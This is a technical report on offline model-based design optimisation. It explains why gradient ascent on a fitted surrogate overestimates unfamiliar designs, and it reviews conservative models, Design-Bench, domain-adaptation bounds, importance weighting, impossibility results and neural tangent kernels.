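# Bidirectional Mappings and Invariant Representations for Offline Design Optimisation

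## Offline design and why optimisers find a surrogate's errors

Offline design optimisation is the search for a better molecule, protein, robot or controller using only a fixed set of past designs and their measured scores. Machine-learning researchers usually call it offline model-based optimisation. It is "offline" because no new designs can be measured until the search is over. Researchers work under this restriction because synthesising a protein or building an aircraft takes time and money, and testing it can be dangerous, while laboratories and firms often have large archives of earlier experiments.

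A design *x* is a list of numbers or symbols, such as the amount of each element in a material or the letters of a DNA sequence. An unknown function *f*, the objective, gives every design its true score. The dataset consists of pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), where each *y* is the score of the design *x* it is paired with. The task is to use only these pairs to find a design *x*\* that makes *f*(*x*\*) as high as possible.

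In the more familiar online setting, an algorithm proposes a design, someone measures it, and the result improves the next proposal. A wrong guess uses up only one measurement, so online methods deliberately try designs whose performance is uncertain. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), describes the offline setting as active learning with zero rounds. With no new measurements to correct it, a wrong guess becomes the final answer.

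An offline method can sometimes find a design better than any in its dataset without measuring anything new. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the field's standard set of test problems, gives the example of a score that is a sum of contributions from separate parts of the design. The dataset may contain the best version of each part, but in different designs, and a method that learns the separate contributions can combine the best parts. Something like this holds for some proteins, whose fluorescence is roughly a sum of contributions from neighbouring amino acids. Nothing in the problem guarantees that a particular dataset has such a structure.

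### Climbing a fitted model

The basic recipe has two steps. First, fit a neural network *f̂* to the data by choosing its weights *θ* to minimise the average squared error:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

The fitted network is the surrogate, a stand-in for the objective that anyone can query for free. Second, freeze the weights and change the design instead. Starting from a good design in the dataset, compute the gradient of the prediction with respect to *x*, which gives, for each component of the design, how fast the prediction rises as that component increases. Then move the design a little way along the gradient and repeat:

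$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x \hat f_{\theta^*}(x_t)$$

Here *η* is the step size. After *T* steps the procedure returns *x*_T as its proposal. In the version that Trabucco and colleagues use as a baseline, *T* is 200 and the search starts from the 128 best designs in the data.

A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Let the true score be *f*(*x*) = 6*x* − *x*², which has a peak of 9 at *x* = 3. The dataset holds three designs, *x* = 0, 1 and 2, with scores 0, 5 and 8. A straight line fitted by least squares has slope 4 and predicts 0.33, 4.33 and 8.33 at these points, so its error on the data is at most 0.67. Gradient ascent on this line with a step size of 0.25 increases *x* by 1 at each step.

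| Steps | Design *x* | Predicted score | True score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8.33 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 12.33 | 9 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 16.33 | 8 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 20.33 | 5 | 15.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 24.33 | 0 | 24.33 |

The first step produces a better design than any in the dataset. Every later step makes the design worse while the prediction keeps rising, so anyone who sees only the prediction would pick the last row, where the model overestimates most.

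A surrogate whose errors average to zero also does badly, so the problem is not just that a straight line is a crude model that leans the wrong way outside the data. Suppose four unfamiliar designs each have a true score of 5, and the surrogate's errors on them are −4, −2, +1 and +5. The errors average to zero, and the predictions are 1, 3, 6 and 10. The search returns the design with the prediction of 10, which is worth 5, and passes over a familiar design whose true score and prediction are both 8. Because each prediction is the true score plus an error, maximising it favours large positive errors as well as high true scores. The true score decides the outcome near the data, where errors are small, but the errors decide it far from the data, where they are large.

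The problem is worse in real design spaces, which have many dimensions and contain good designs in only a small fraction of their volume. When Trabucco and colleagues drew 3,200 designs uniformly at random from the design spaces of several of their tasks, these generally scored below the best design in the dataset. Most directions out of the data therefore lead to poor designs, and the squared-error fit does not constrain the surrogate there. The same paper compares the designs found by optimising the surrogate with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. Both are produced in much the same way, by following the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input.

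The surrogate is least reliable on out-of-distribution designs, meaning those unlike the data, but these are also where the improvements are. A design better than every recorded one usually has to differ from them, and the best designs tend to lie in the thin tail of the dataset. Keeping the search close to the data therefore limits the surrogate's errors but gives up most of the improvement the search was meant to find. Offline methods differ mainly in how they handle this conflict.

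### Pessimism

The standard answer is pessimism, or conservatism: lower the surrogate's predictions on unfamiliar designs so that the search no longer finds them attractive. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this with a change to the training loss, and their conservative objective models (COMs) have become the usual point of comparison. During training, they take designs from the dataset and run 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, which yields the kind of design that the later search would reach. Call the distribution of these designs *μ*. The loss then has two parts, a penalty and the ordinary squared error:

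$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[\hat f_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\hat f_\theta(x)]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[(\hat f_\theta(x)-y)^2\right]$$

The first expectation pushes predictions down at the designs that gradient ascent reaches. The second pushes them up on the data, since otherwise they would fall everywhere. The weight *α* sets how much the penalty matters relative to accuracy. After training, the search again uses plain gradient ascent for the same 50 steps, so that it stays in the region where the penalty has acted.

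In the toy problem, with four ascent steps instead of 50 and the reached designs held fixed at each refit, the slope of the fitted line settles at 4/(1 + 1.5*α*). At *α* = 0 this is the old line, and the search goes to *x* = 6, where the true score is 0. At *α* = 2 the slope is 1 and the search ends at *x* = 3, the true peak. The surrogate predicts a score of only 6.33 there, while the true score is 9. At *α* = 10 the slope is 0.25 and the search reaches only *x* = 2.25, with a true score of 8.44, hardly better than the best design it started with.

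Pessimism protects against the runaway climb. Trabucco and colleagues prove that with a large enough *α* the surrogate's average prediction over the designs that ascent reaches is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the true score can change as the design changes, and it uses an idealised model of how networks train. The bound applies only to the average, so the surrogate may still overrate a single design. Their experiments are consistent with the table above. Ascent on an ordinary surrogate can reach good designs if it is stopped at the right moment, but the true scores fall after that, whereas with COMs they stay level over many more steps.

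The penalty applies to every design that ascent reaches, including the good ones. Too large a penalty keeps the search close to the data, and the right size is hard to know, because choosing *α* = 2 in the toy problem required knowledge of the true peak. The COMs paper replaces *α* with a cap on the gap between the two average predictions, puts all scores on a common scale, and uses one cap for every continuous task and another for every discrete one. It reports that the results are robust to the exact value. However, Qi, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning*, write that conservative methods can be overly conservative and are quite sensitive to settings of this kind. They were proposing a rival method, but two of them, Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine, also co-wrote the COMs paper and so know the method well.

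### Design-Bench

Most papers in the field test such claims on a common benchmark, Design-Bench, which supplies datasets, a way to compute true scores for new designs, and a fixed protocol. The table lists the tasks relevant to the two methods covered here, with scores on a scale explained below.

| Task | The design | Size of a design | Designs available | Best available score | Source of true scores |
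|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | chemical formula of a material | 86 numbers | 17,010 | 0.400 | trained model |
| Ant | body of a four-legged robot | 60 numbers | 10,004 | 0.565 | simulator |
| D'Kitty | body of another four-legged robot | 56 numbers | 10,004 | 0.884 | simulator |
| Hopper | weights of a controller network | 5,126 numbers | 3,200 | 1.000 | simulator |
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence | 8 letters | 32,898 | 0.439 | lookup table |
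| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence | 10 letters | 50,000 | 0.467 | lookup table |
| GFP | protein sequence | 237 letters | 5,000 | 0.789 | trained model |
| UTR | DNA sequence | 50 letters | 140,000 | 0.593 | trained model |

In Superconductor the goal is a high critical temperature, the temperature below which a material conducts without resistance. In Ant and D'Kitty a controller already trained on many body shapes drives the robot, and the design sets only the size, orientation and position of the limbs. The Hopper designs are snapshots of a neural network that makes a simulated one-legged robot hop, saved at intervals over 32 training runs. The goal is DNA that binds strongly to a particular regulatory protein in the two TF Bind tasks, a brighter fluorescent protein in GFP, and a sequence that raises the expression of a gene in UTR.

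For most tasks, Trabucco and colleagues withhold the best designs, so that a method has room to improve on the ones it is given. In TF Bind 8, for instance, they provide the worse-scoring half of the sequences, and in Superconductor the lower 80 per cent of 21,263 materials. Sources differ on how many designs remain for the two robot bodies. The Design-Bench paper describes removing the top 40 per cent of 25,009 designs, which would leave about 15,000. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Learning for Offline Infinite-width Model-based Optimization*, list 10,004, which matches keeping only the bottom 40 per cent. The Hopper dataset has no designs withheld, so its best available score is already 1.

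The protocol lets each method propose 128 candidates. The benchmark's true-score function, which the method may not consult during training or tuning, then rates all of them, and the headline result is the best of the 128, averaged over eight runs. Because raw scores have different units, papers report a normalised score,

$$y_{\text{norm}} = \frac{y-y_{\min}}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from the full dataset, including the designs withheld from the method. A result above 1 beats every design that anyone recorded for the task.

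Scoring a method by the best of its 128 candidates overstates the performance of methods that often fail and occasionally succeed. On Hopper, plain gradient ascent averages 1.035 for its best candidate and 0.092 for its median one. The best score is relevant to a laboratory that can test all 128 candidates, but the median is more useful if it can test only one. Many papers also report the median, usually in an appendix.

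The source of the true scores matters just as much. A lookup table holds real measurements of every possible sequence, and a simulator applies the same rules to every design, however much it differs from a physical robot. A benchmark cannot measure new designs for Superconductor, GFP or UTR, so it scores them with an oracle, a model trained on the full dataset, including the withheld designs. The oracle's ranking of held-out designs has a correlation with the real ranking of about 0.92 for Superconductor, 0.85 for GFP and 0.64 for UTR, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The oracle is itself a surrogate with better data, so a proposal far from all known materials may owe its score to the oracle's errors. Kim and colleagues list this as a limitation of scientific design benchmarks and call the resulting evaluations less convincing. Trabucco and colleagues left GFP and UTR out of their main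 suite because the tasks could not separate one method from another. On GFP, eight of the ten methods they ran scored either 0.864 or 0.865. Later papers still used both tasks.

Two methods from 2022 address the same overestimation without starting from pessimism. In bidirectional learning (BDI), Chen and colleagues fix a high target score in advance, then search for a design such that a model trained only on that design and its target score could predict the scores in the dataset. A design that has nothing in common with the data fails this test, even if an ordinary surrogate scores it highly.

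In invariant objective models (IOM), Qi and colleagues train the surrogate's internal features to have the same distribution for proposed designs as for the data. The features then no longer distinguish a proposal far from the data, and its predicted score drops towards the dataset's average, so gradient ascent does not raise the score by moving there.

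## Treating proposed designs as a shifted target domain

Domain adaptation studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another, and it gives a precise account of why a surrogate fails on proposed designs. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a labelling function that gives the correct answer for each input. A model is trained on the source domain, but its predictions matter on the target domain. Their example is a spam filter trained on current users' email and then adapted for a new user, whose mail is different.

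In offline design the source domain is the distribution of designs in the dataset, and the target domain is the distribution of designs that the search returns. Qi and colleagues run gradient ascent on the surrogate from many designs in the dataset and treat the end points as a sample from the target domain. The labelling function is the objective *f*, which is the same in both domains because, for example, a robot with given limb lengths moves equally well whether its design came from the dataset or the optimiser.

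Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule that links input to score stays the same. The distribution of scores can also change, and either change can happen without the other. In the toy problem of the previous section, where *f*(*x*) = 6*x* − *x*², the dataset holds the designs 0, 1 and 2 with scores 0, 5 and 8. Suppose a search returns the designs 4, 5 and 6. Their true scores are 8, 5 and 0, so every design is new but the distribution of scores is unchanged. If the search returned 2.5, 3 and 3.5 instead, the scores would be 8.75, 9 and 8.75. Both the designs and the scores would then have shifted, which is the aim of the search.

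Successful design therefore always changes the distributions of both designs and scores. Researchers can compare proposed designs with the data before measuring anything, but the new scores stay unknown until the search is over. The usual correction for a change in scores does not help either, because it assumes that inputs with a given score look the same in both domains. But in the toy problem, a score of 8 corresponds to *x* = 2 in the dataset and *x* = 4 among the proposals.

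### A bound on the target error

How badly can a model trained on the source do on the target? Ben-David and colleagues answer this for binary classification, where a model *h* sorts inputs into two classes and its error is the probability that it sorts one wrongly. Let *H* be the set of models that training can choose from, and write *ε*_S and *ε*_T for the errors on source and target. Then for every *h* in *H*,

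$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda$$

The full theorem adds a term for estimating *d* from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The source error *ε*_S(*h*) is what ordinary training reduces. The discrepancy *d*(*S*, *T*) measures how far apart the domains are from the point of view of the models in *H*:

$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim S}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim T}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

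It is large when two models in *H* agree on nearly all the data but disagree on the proposals, in which case we cannot tell from the data which model to trust. The last term, *λ*, is the smallest combined source and target error that any single model in *H* achieves. If no model does well on both domains, *λ* is large and there is little point in training on the source.

To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the model that achieves *λ*. The error rate of *h* on the target is at most the error rate of *h*\* there plus the rate at which the two models disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½*d* higher than on the source, where it is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the result.

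We can turn the toy problem into classification by calling a design good if its true score is at least 5. The data (0, 1, 2) are then bad, good, good, and the runaway proposals (4, 5, 6) are good, good, bad. The table shows how the terms of the bound trade off for three choices of *H*.

| Models in *H* | Model used | Source error | Half the discrepancy | *λ* | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
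| "good if *x* ≥ *t*", any *t* | *t* = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| "good if *x* ≥ *t*", *t* = 1 or 2 | *t* = 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "always good" | the only one | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

If *t* can be chosen freely, two models can disagree on all the data and on none of the proposals. The bound then exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because no error can exceed 1. A smaller *H* reduces the discrepancy, to zero if *H* contains a single model, but it raises the source error and *λ*. A representation that hides the differences between data and proposals restricts the surrogate in a similar way. The known lower bounds on error with invariant features come from the risk that *λ* rises unnoticed.

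Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate quantities like the discrepancy without scores, by training a classifier to separate source inputs from target inputs. The more mistakes the classifier makes, the closer the domains. *λ* can't be estimated this way because it depends on target answers. In offline design, *λ* would be zero if *H* contained the true objective, but the data alone cannot confirm that it does. The theorem also concerns classification, while a surrogate predicts a number. Ben-David and colleagues note that other losses lead to other forms of the bound.

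### The algorithm chooses its own target

An engineer adapting an email filter to a new user cannot choose what mail that user receives. In offline design, the search determines the target distribution, because the target consists of the designs it returns. Qi and colleagues build their method on this difference. They accept that no domain adaptation method can predict accurately on an arbitrary unseen distribution, but a design method can reduce the shift both by changing the surrogate's features and by changing which designs it proposes.

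A small shift alone is not enough, because what matters is the true score of the proposals, and this is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[f(x)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[\hat f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[|\hat f(x)-f(x)|\big]$$

so a method has to find proposals with a high predicted score and a small error together. The target also moves while the method is working on it. Each time the surrogate changes, gradient ascent ends somewhere else, and a correction fitted to the old proposals may be wrong for the new ones.

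BDI and IOM are two ways to address this problem. Other researchers have tried simpler methods that act on only the model or only the designs.

### Reweighting the data towards the proposals

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, leave the search unrestricted and retrain the surrogate as the search moves. They call the surrogate an oracle, but Design-Bench uses that word for the model that supplies true scores, so this report says "surrogate". Their search maintains a probability distribution over designs, *p*_θ, and updates it in rounds. In each round, the algorithm samples designs from *p*_θ, weights them by the surrogate's probability that they meet the goal (for instance, a critical temperature above some threshold), and refits *p*_θ to the weighted samples. This moves *p*_θ towards designs that the surrogate rates highly.

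Autofocusing adds one more step to each round. The algorithm refits the surrogate to the original dataset, but gives each training example the weight

$$w_i=\frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_0(x_i)}$$

where *p*₀ is an estimate of the distribution that the data came from. A past design that the current search would often propose counts for more, and one that it has left behind counts for less. The ratio is the right weight because, for any quantity *g*, the average of *g* over the search distribution equals the average of *w* times *g* over the data distribution. The refit therefore estimates how well the surrogate would fit the proposals without any score for a proposal. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and it is the classic remedy for covariate shift.

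The method is based on what Fannjiang and Listgarten call the oracle gap, the average difference over *p*_θ between the true probability of meeting the goal and the surrogate's probability. The true value of the search's objective differs from the predicted value by at most this gap. They prove that the gap is at most √(*ε*/2) when the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted score distributions is at most *ε*. The weighted refit aims to minimise this divergence. They concede that it is not clear how to estimate the gap, so a user cannot use it to check whether the surrogate can be trusted.

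In the toy problem, a search that favours larger *x* might give the designs 0, 1 and 2 the weights 0.1, 0.4 and 2.5. The slope of the fitted line then falls from 4 to 3.53, and the prediction at the true peak, *x* = 3, falls from 12.33 to 11.57, closer to the true score of 9. The surrogate improves close to the data, but its slope stays positive, so gradient ascent still runs on to *x* = 6 and beyond. Even if the weights favoured the right-hand designs as strongly as possible, the line would pass through the last two points with a slope of 3.

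The weights also use up data. Fannjiang and Listgarten track this with the effective sample size,

$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the number of examples when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single example carries all the weight. In the toy case three designs are worth 1.4. Larger datasets do not escape the problem. Suppose that the data and the search distribution are bell curves of equal width, and that the search has moved *m* standard deviations away. The useful share of the data is then about e^(−*m*²). Out of 10,000 designs, roughly 3,700 still count after a move of one standard deviation, 180 after two, and one after three. In many dimensions the loss comes much sooner. If a design consists of 60 independent numbers, as many as in the Ant task, a move of half a standard deviation in each leaves e^(−15) of the data, less than one part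 in three million.

Fannjiang and Listgarten offer several ways to reduce variance by accepting some bias. A user can skip the refit when *n*_e is too small, restrict how far the search may move, or raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives the ordinary unweighted surrogate. They report experiments in which adding the refit to a method that already keeps the search near the data improved on that method alone.

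Importance weighting is exact only if the labelling function is the same in both domains and the source covers every region that the target covers. Design optimisation meets the first condition by construction, but usually breaks the second when the proposed designs are new. Reweighting the source data cannot provide information about regions where there is no data.

### Restraining the designs with a critic

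The opposite approach leaves the surrogate unchanged and limits the designs. *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (2024) trains a second network, the source critic, to give high values to designs from the dataset and low values to generated ones. The critic *c*\* maximises the difference between its average values on the data and on the proposals, over all functions whose output changes by at most *K* per unit of distance in the design space. This limit stops the difference from growing arbitrarily large, and its maximum is *K* times the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one would have to move the proposals to turn them into the data.

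The search then maximises the surrogate's prediction subject to a constraint:

$$c^*(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D}[c^*(x')]$$

A proposed design must resemble the data at least as closely as the average past design does. The critic serves the same purpose as the classifier that Ben-David and colleagues train to estimate a discrepancy, except that here its output guides the choice of designs.

The threshold is the weak point, because the best designs in a dataset are seldom its most typical. In the toy problem with the runaway proposals 4, 5 and 6, if *K* is 1, the best critic over this range is *c*(*x*) = −*x*. Its average on the data is −1, so within this range the constraint allows only designs with *x* ≤ 1. That excludes the peak at *x* = 3 and even *x* = 2, the best design in the dataset. The published method regularises the search dynamically, so it may not enforce the limit this strictly.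 Still, the critic takes only designs as input, not their scores, so an unfamiliar design that the surrogate rates correctly is treated the same as one that it wildly overrates. Errors within the permitted region also remain.

### Functions that no dataset can optimise

*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proves that a large dataset and a good surrogate do not, in general, remove the need to account for the shift between the dataset and the proposed designs. The paper studies a discrete problem in which an algorithm must choose at most *k* items out of *n* to maximise a score, and sees only the scores of sets sampled from some distribution.

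The result concerns coverage functions. Each item covers some elements of a larger collection, as an advertising site reaches certain people, and a set's score is the total weight of the elements its items cover. If an algorithm can query the score of any set, a simple greedy procedure comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of the optimum. A learner can also use polynomially many samples to predict the score of nearly every further set from the same distribution to within any fixed percentage. Yet for every sampling distribution there are coverage functions on which no algorithm that sees only such samples, however much computing time it has, can guarantee a fraction of the optimum better than about *n*^(−1/5), where *n* is the number of items. For *n* = 100,000 this is a tenth, ignoring constants. When the collection has only polynomially many elements, the limit is less severe,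 2^(−Ω(√log *n*)), but it still shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

The proof by Balkanski and colleagues puts a small minority of the items into groups of *k*, one good and the rest bad. The remaining items are masking items, which cover the same elements as the grouped ones. A small sample contains only a few items from each group, and the proof gives good and bad groups identical scores for so few items. A large sample almost surely contains enough masking items to cover everything, so its score does not distinguish the groups either. Even an algorithm that works out which items belong together may therefore be unable to tell which group is good, though the good group scores about *n*^(1/5) times as high as a bad one. A surrogate can thus be accurate on almost every set drawn from the source domain and still be useless for finding the best set.

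The limit comes from how much information the samples contain, so better training cannot remove it. It is a worst case, though, and objectives with a helpful structure may avoid it. Balkanski and colleagues show that if the score is a sum of separate contributions and the samples include each item independently, an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum as *n* grows. This agrees with the argument from Design-Bench about combining the best parts of different designs. They also show that a surrogate accurate to within a factor of 1 ± 1/*n*² on every set would be enough to recover the greedy guarantee. Such accuracy is not necessary, because when the score of a set is that of its best item, an algorithm can find the optimum from samples that do not allow it to recover the whole function.

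The obstacle also exists for continuous inputs, which most design tasks have. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates a later result by Balkanski and Singer on convex functions, the bowl-shaped functions that gradient descent minimises easily. For one class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, a learner can predict the values well on average, but no algorithm can guarantee getting much closer than ½ to the minimum value from polynomially many samples.

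Richer data is one way around the impossibility. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) assumes that each sample reveals structural information about the function, such as which elements a set covers rather than only how many. Qian and colleagues object that in practice datasets often contain only scores. But archives of past experiments sometimes contain more information, which most offline design methods don't use.

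### Where the surrogate has to be accurate

If accuracy on the data is not enough and accuracy everywhere is too much to require, accuracy on some smaller region should suffice. Two theory papers from 2026 identify different regions.

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, March 2026) argues that a surrogate's ranking of designs matters more than its predicted values. A surrogate that overrated every design by exactly 100 would lead a search to the same place as a perfect one. The paper bounds the probability that a surrogate ranks a near-optimal design no higher than a clearly worse one. The bound combines the ranking error on the training pairs, two terms for model complexity and sample size, and a shift term. Under a smoothness assumption, the shift term depends on the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the data. The target domain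 here is the region of the best designs, regardless of which designs the optimiser proposes.

They conclude that offline optimisation is intrinsically unreliable when the best designs are far from the data. The theorem does not quite establish this, because it gives only an upper bound on the error, and the error can be small even when the bound is large. Establishing it would require an impossibility proof like those of Balkanski and colleagues. Experiments provide more direct evidence. On the Branin function, a standard two-dimensional test problem, Lyu and colleagues trained surrogates on the worst 60 per cent of the designs and found that ranking errors grew as the comparison included designs further from the data.

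They also claim that ranking losses have strictly better guarantees than squared error, but the comparison is uneven because only their bound for ranking includes the shift term. The squared-error bound omits it because the proof treats the training data as if it came in equal parts from the near-optimal and the remaining designs, which leaves no shift to bound.

Qian and colleagues propose a condition called algorithm-dependent learnability, under which, with high probability, the surrogate's predictions lie within a factor of 1 ± *β* of the truth at every design the optimiser evaluates while running on the surrogate. They prove that this is enough to give the greedy procedure close to its usual guarantee on coverage functions and related functions. The guarantee weakens quickly as prediction error grows. With ten items to choose, their formula guarantees 65 per cent of the optimum for a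 perfect surrogate, 59 per cent if every prediction is within 1 per cent of the truth, and 30 per cent if every prediction is within 10 per cent.

For gradient methods the condition concerns slopes. Suppose the objective is convex and the search minimises it by *T* steps of projected gradient descent, which returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. Let *D* be the width of that region and *G* the steepest true slope. If the surrogate's gradient is within *ζ* of the true gradient at every point visited, the average of the visited points has an error of at most

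$$\frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt T}+\zeta D$$

Only the first part vanishes with more steps. The toy problem, turned upside down, is an example. At *x* = 2 the fitted line is off by only 0.33 in value, but its slope is 4 where the true slope is 2, and by *x* = 6 the slopes differ by 10. The small error on the data did not reveal the slope error, because squared error compares values and gradient ascent uses slopes.

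These theorems do not contradict the impossibility results, because a learner cannot meet their condition for the hard coverage functions. To meet it, the greedy procedure would have to evaluate sets that distinguish the good group from the others. A user also cannot check the condition on a real problem, because it depends on the true scores or slopes of designs that nobody has measured. Qian and colleagues use the condition to motivate their own method, which they test against 24 others on Design-Bench. They describe the connection between theorem and method as "motivational rather than a formal implication".

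## Infinitely wide networks and the closed-form training they allow

To apply BDI's test to one candidate design, we can train a network on the design and its target score, then measure the network's error on the dataset. Improving the candidate is harder because we have to work out how the error changes with the design, and the design affects the error only through the training run.

### Differentiating through a training run

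Write *x*_h for the candidate and *y*_h for its target score. The search consists of two optimisation problems, one nested inside the other:

$$\min_{x_h}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_{\theta^*(x_h)}(x_i)\big)^2\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(x_h)=\arg\min_\theta\ \big(y_h-f_\theta(x_h)\big)^2+\beta\|\theta\|^2$$

The inner problem trains the network on the candidate, and the outer problem changes the candidate. The *β* term penalises large weights, because countless settings of the weights would otherwise fit a single training point exactly. For an ordinary network, the inner problem has no closed-form solution. Training reaches a solution in many small steps from a random start, and computing an exact gradient with respect to *x*_h would require backpropagating through every step.

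A common shortcut replaces the whole training run with one step of gradient descent:

$$\theta'(x_h)=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(y_h-f_\theta(x_h)\big)^2$$

This is an explicit function of *x*_h, so a computer can differentiate it. However, the formula already contains a gradient, so differentiating it requires second-order derivatives. In *Dataset Meta-Learning from Kernel Ridge-Regression*, Nguyen, Chen and Lee (2020) give this as a reason to avoid general learning algorithms in problems of this kind.

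The shortcut can also move the design in the wrong direction. Suppose a model with a single weight, *f*(*x*) = *θx*, starts at *θ* = 0 and is trained without the penalty. The candidate is *x*_h = 2 with a target score of 10, and the dataset holds one design, *x* = 1, with a score of 4. Full training gives *θ* = 10/2 = 5, so the model predicts 5 for the data point, which is too high. Moving the candidate up to 2.5 lowers the weight to 4 and corrects the prediction.

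One gradient step gives *θ* = 2*ηx*_h*y*_h instead. With *η* = 0.125 this is also 5, so the step reproduces the trained model. But the one-step weight rises with *x*_h, whereas the trained weight falls, so the search moves the candidate down to 1.6. A model fully trained on that design would predict 6.25 for the data point, worse than before. The step size that completes training at *x*_h = 2 is wrong for every other design, and the gradient does not account for this. Chen and colleagues attribute the much poorer designs they obtained with a finite network, especially in high dimensions, to such inaccurate updates.

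### Kernel ridge regression

The inner problem has an exact solution if the model is linear in its weights. Such a model can still be a curved function of the design. It first converts each design into a feature vector *ψ*(*x*) by a fixed rule, and then predicts the score as *w*·*ψ*(*x*), where *w* holds the weights. The kernel is the function

$$k(x,x')=\psi(x)\cdot\psi(x')$$

which measures how similar two designs are. Ridge regression chooses *w* to minimise the squared error on the training designs plus *β*‖*w*‖². The best *w* is always a weighted sum of the training designs' feature vectors, so the prediction depends on the features only through the kernel:

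$$\hat f(x)=K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X)+\beta I\big)^{-1}y$$

Here *K*(*X*, *X*) is the table of similarities between all pairs of training designs, *K*(*x*, *X*) is the row of similarities between the new design and each training design, *I* is the identity matrix, and *y* lists the training scores. This is kernel ridge regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities and the weights are found by solving a set of linear equations.

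For a two-point example, let the similarity be 1 for identical designs and halve with each unit of distance, so that *k*(*x*, *x*′) = 2^(−|*x* − *x*′|). The training designs are *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, with scores 5 and 8. With *β* = 1, the weights are

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\0.5&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}5\\8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.6\\3.6\end{pmatrix}$$

A new design at *x* = 3 has similarities 0.25 and 0.5 to the training designs, so its predicted score is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 2.2. A penalty this large also shrinks the prediction at *x* = 2 to 4.4, although the training score there is 8. With *β* = 0, the model reproduces both training scores and predicts 4 at *x* = 3.

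If the second training design moves to position *x*₂ and keeps its score of 8, the prediction at *x* = 3 with *β* = 0 is 8 × 2^(−(3 − *x*₂)). Moving *x*₂ from 2 to 2.1 raises the prediction from 4 to 4.29, and the slope at *x*₂ = 2 is 2.77. We get the exact effect that changing a training design has on a fully trained model without running any training, and we need only first-order derivatives.

### Why a very wide network is a kernel method

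A neural network is not linear in its weights, but a sufficiently wide one behaves almost as if it were. Let *θ*₀ be the random weights at the start of training. Close to *θ*₀, the output is approximately

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The right-hand side is linear in the weights. Its feature vector is the gradient ∇_θ *f*(*x*), which records how much the output for *x* would change if each weight changed. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, is the similarity between two such gradients:

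$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The neural tangent kernel between two designs, *x* and *x*′, is large when the same weights influence both outputs in the same direction. A training step that raises the prediction for *x*′ then raises the prediction for *x* as well.

The approximation holds only if the weights stay close to their initial values, which they do when the network is wide. Suppose a network has 10,000 units in its last hidden layer and scales its output by 1/√10,000 = 0.01, as the theory assumes. If each of the 10,000 final weights moves by 0.01 in the right direction, the output changes by about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. Each weight moves very little compared with its starting size of about 1, but the output changes as much as training requires. The gradients that serve as features therefore hardly change.

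Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, prove that the difference between a network of width *n* and its linear approximation stays of order 1/√*n* throughout training. They assume squared error and a learning rate below a certain threshold. Jacot and colleagues show the trend in an experiment at finite widths, where after 200 training steps the kernel had visibly grown in a network with 500 units per layer but had hardly changed in one with 10,000.

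In the limit of infinite width, a network trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error predicts Θ(*x*, *X*)Θ(*X*, *X*)⁻¹*y* on average over random starting weights. This is the limit of kernel ridge regression as the ridge penalty *β* tends to zero. A single trained network differs from this average by an amount that depends on its starting weights and is zero at the training points.

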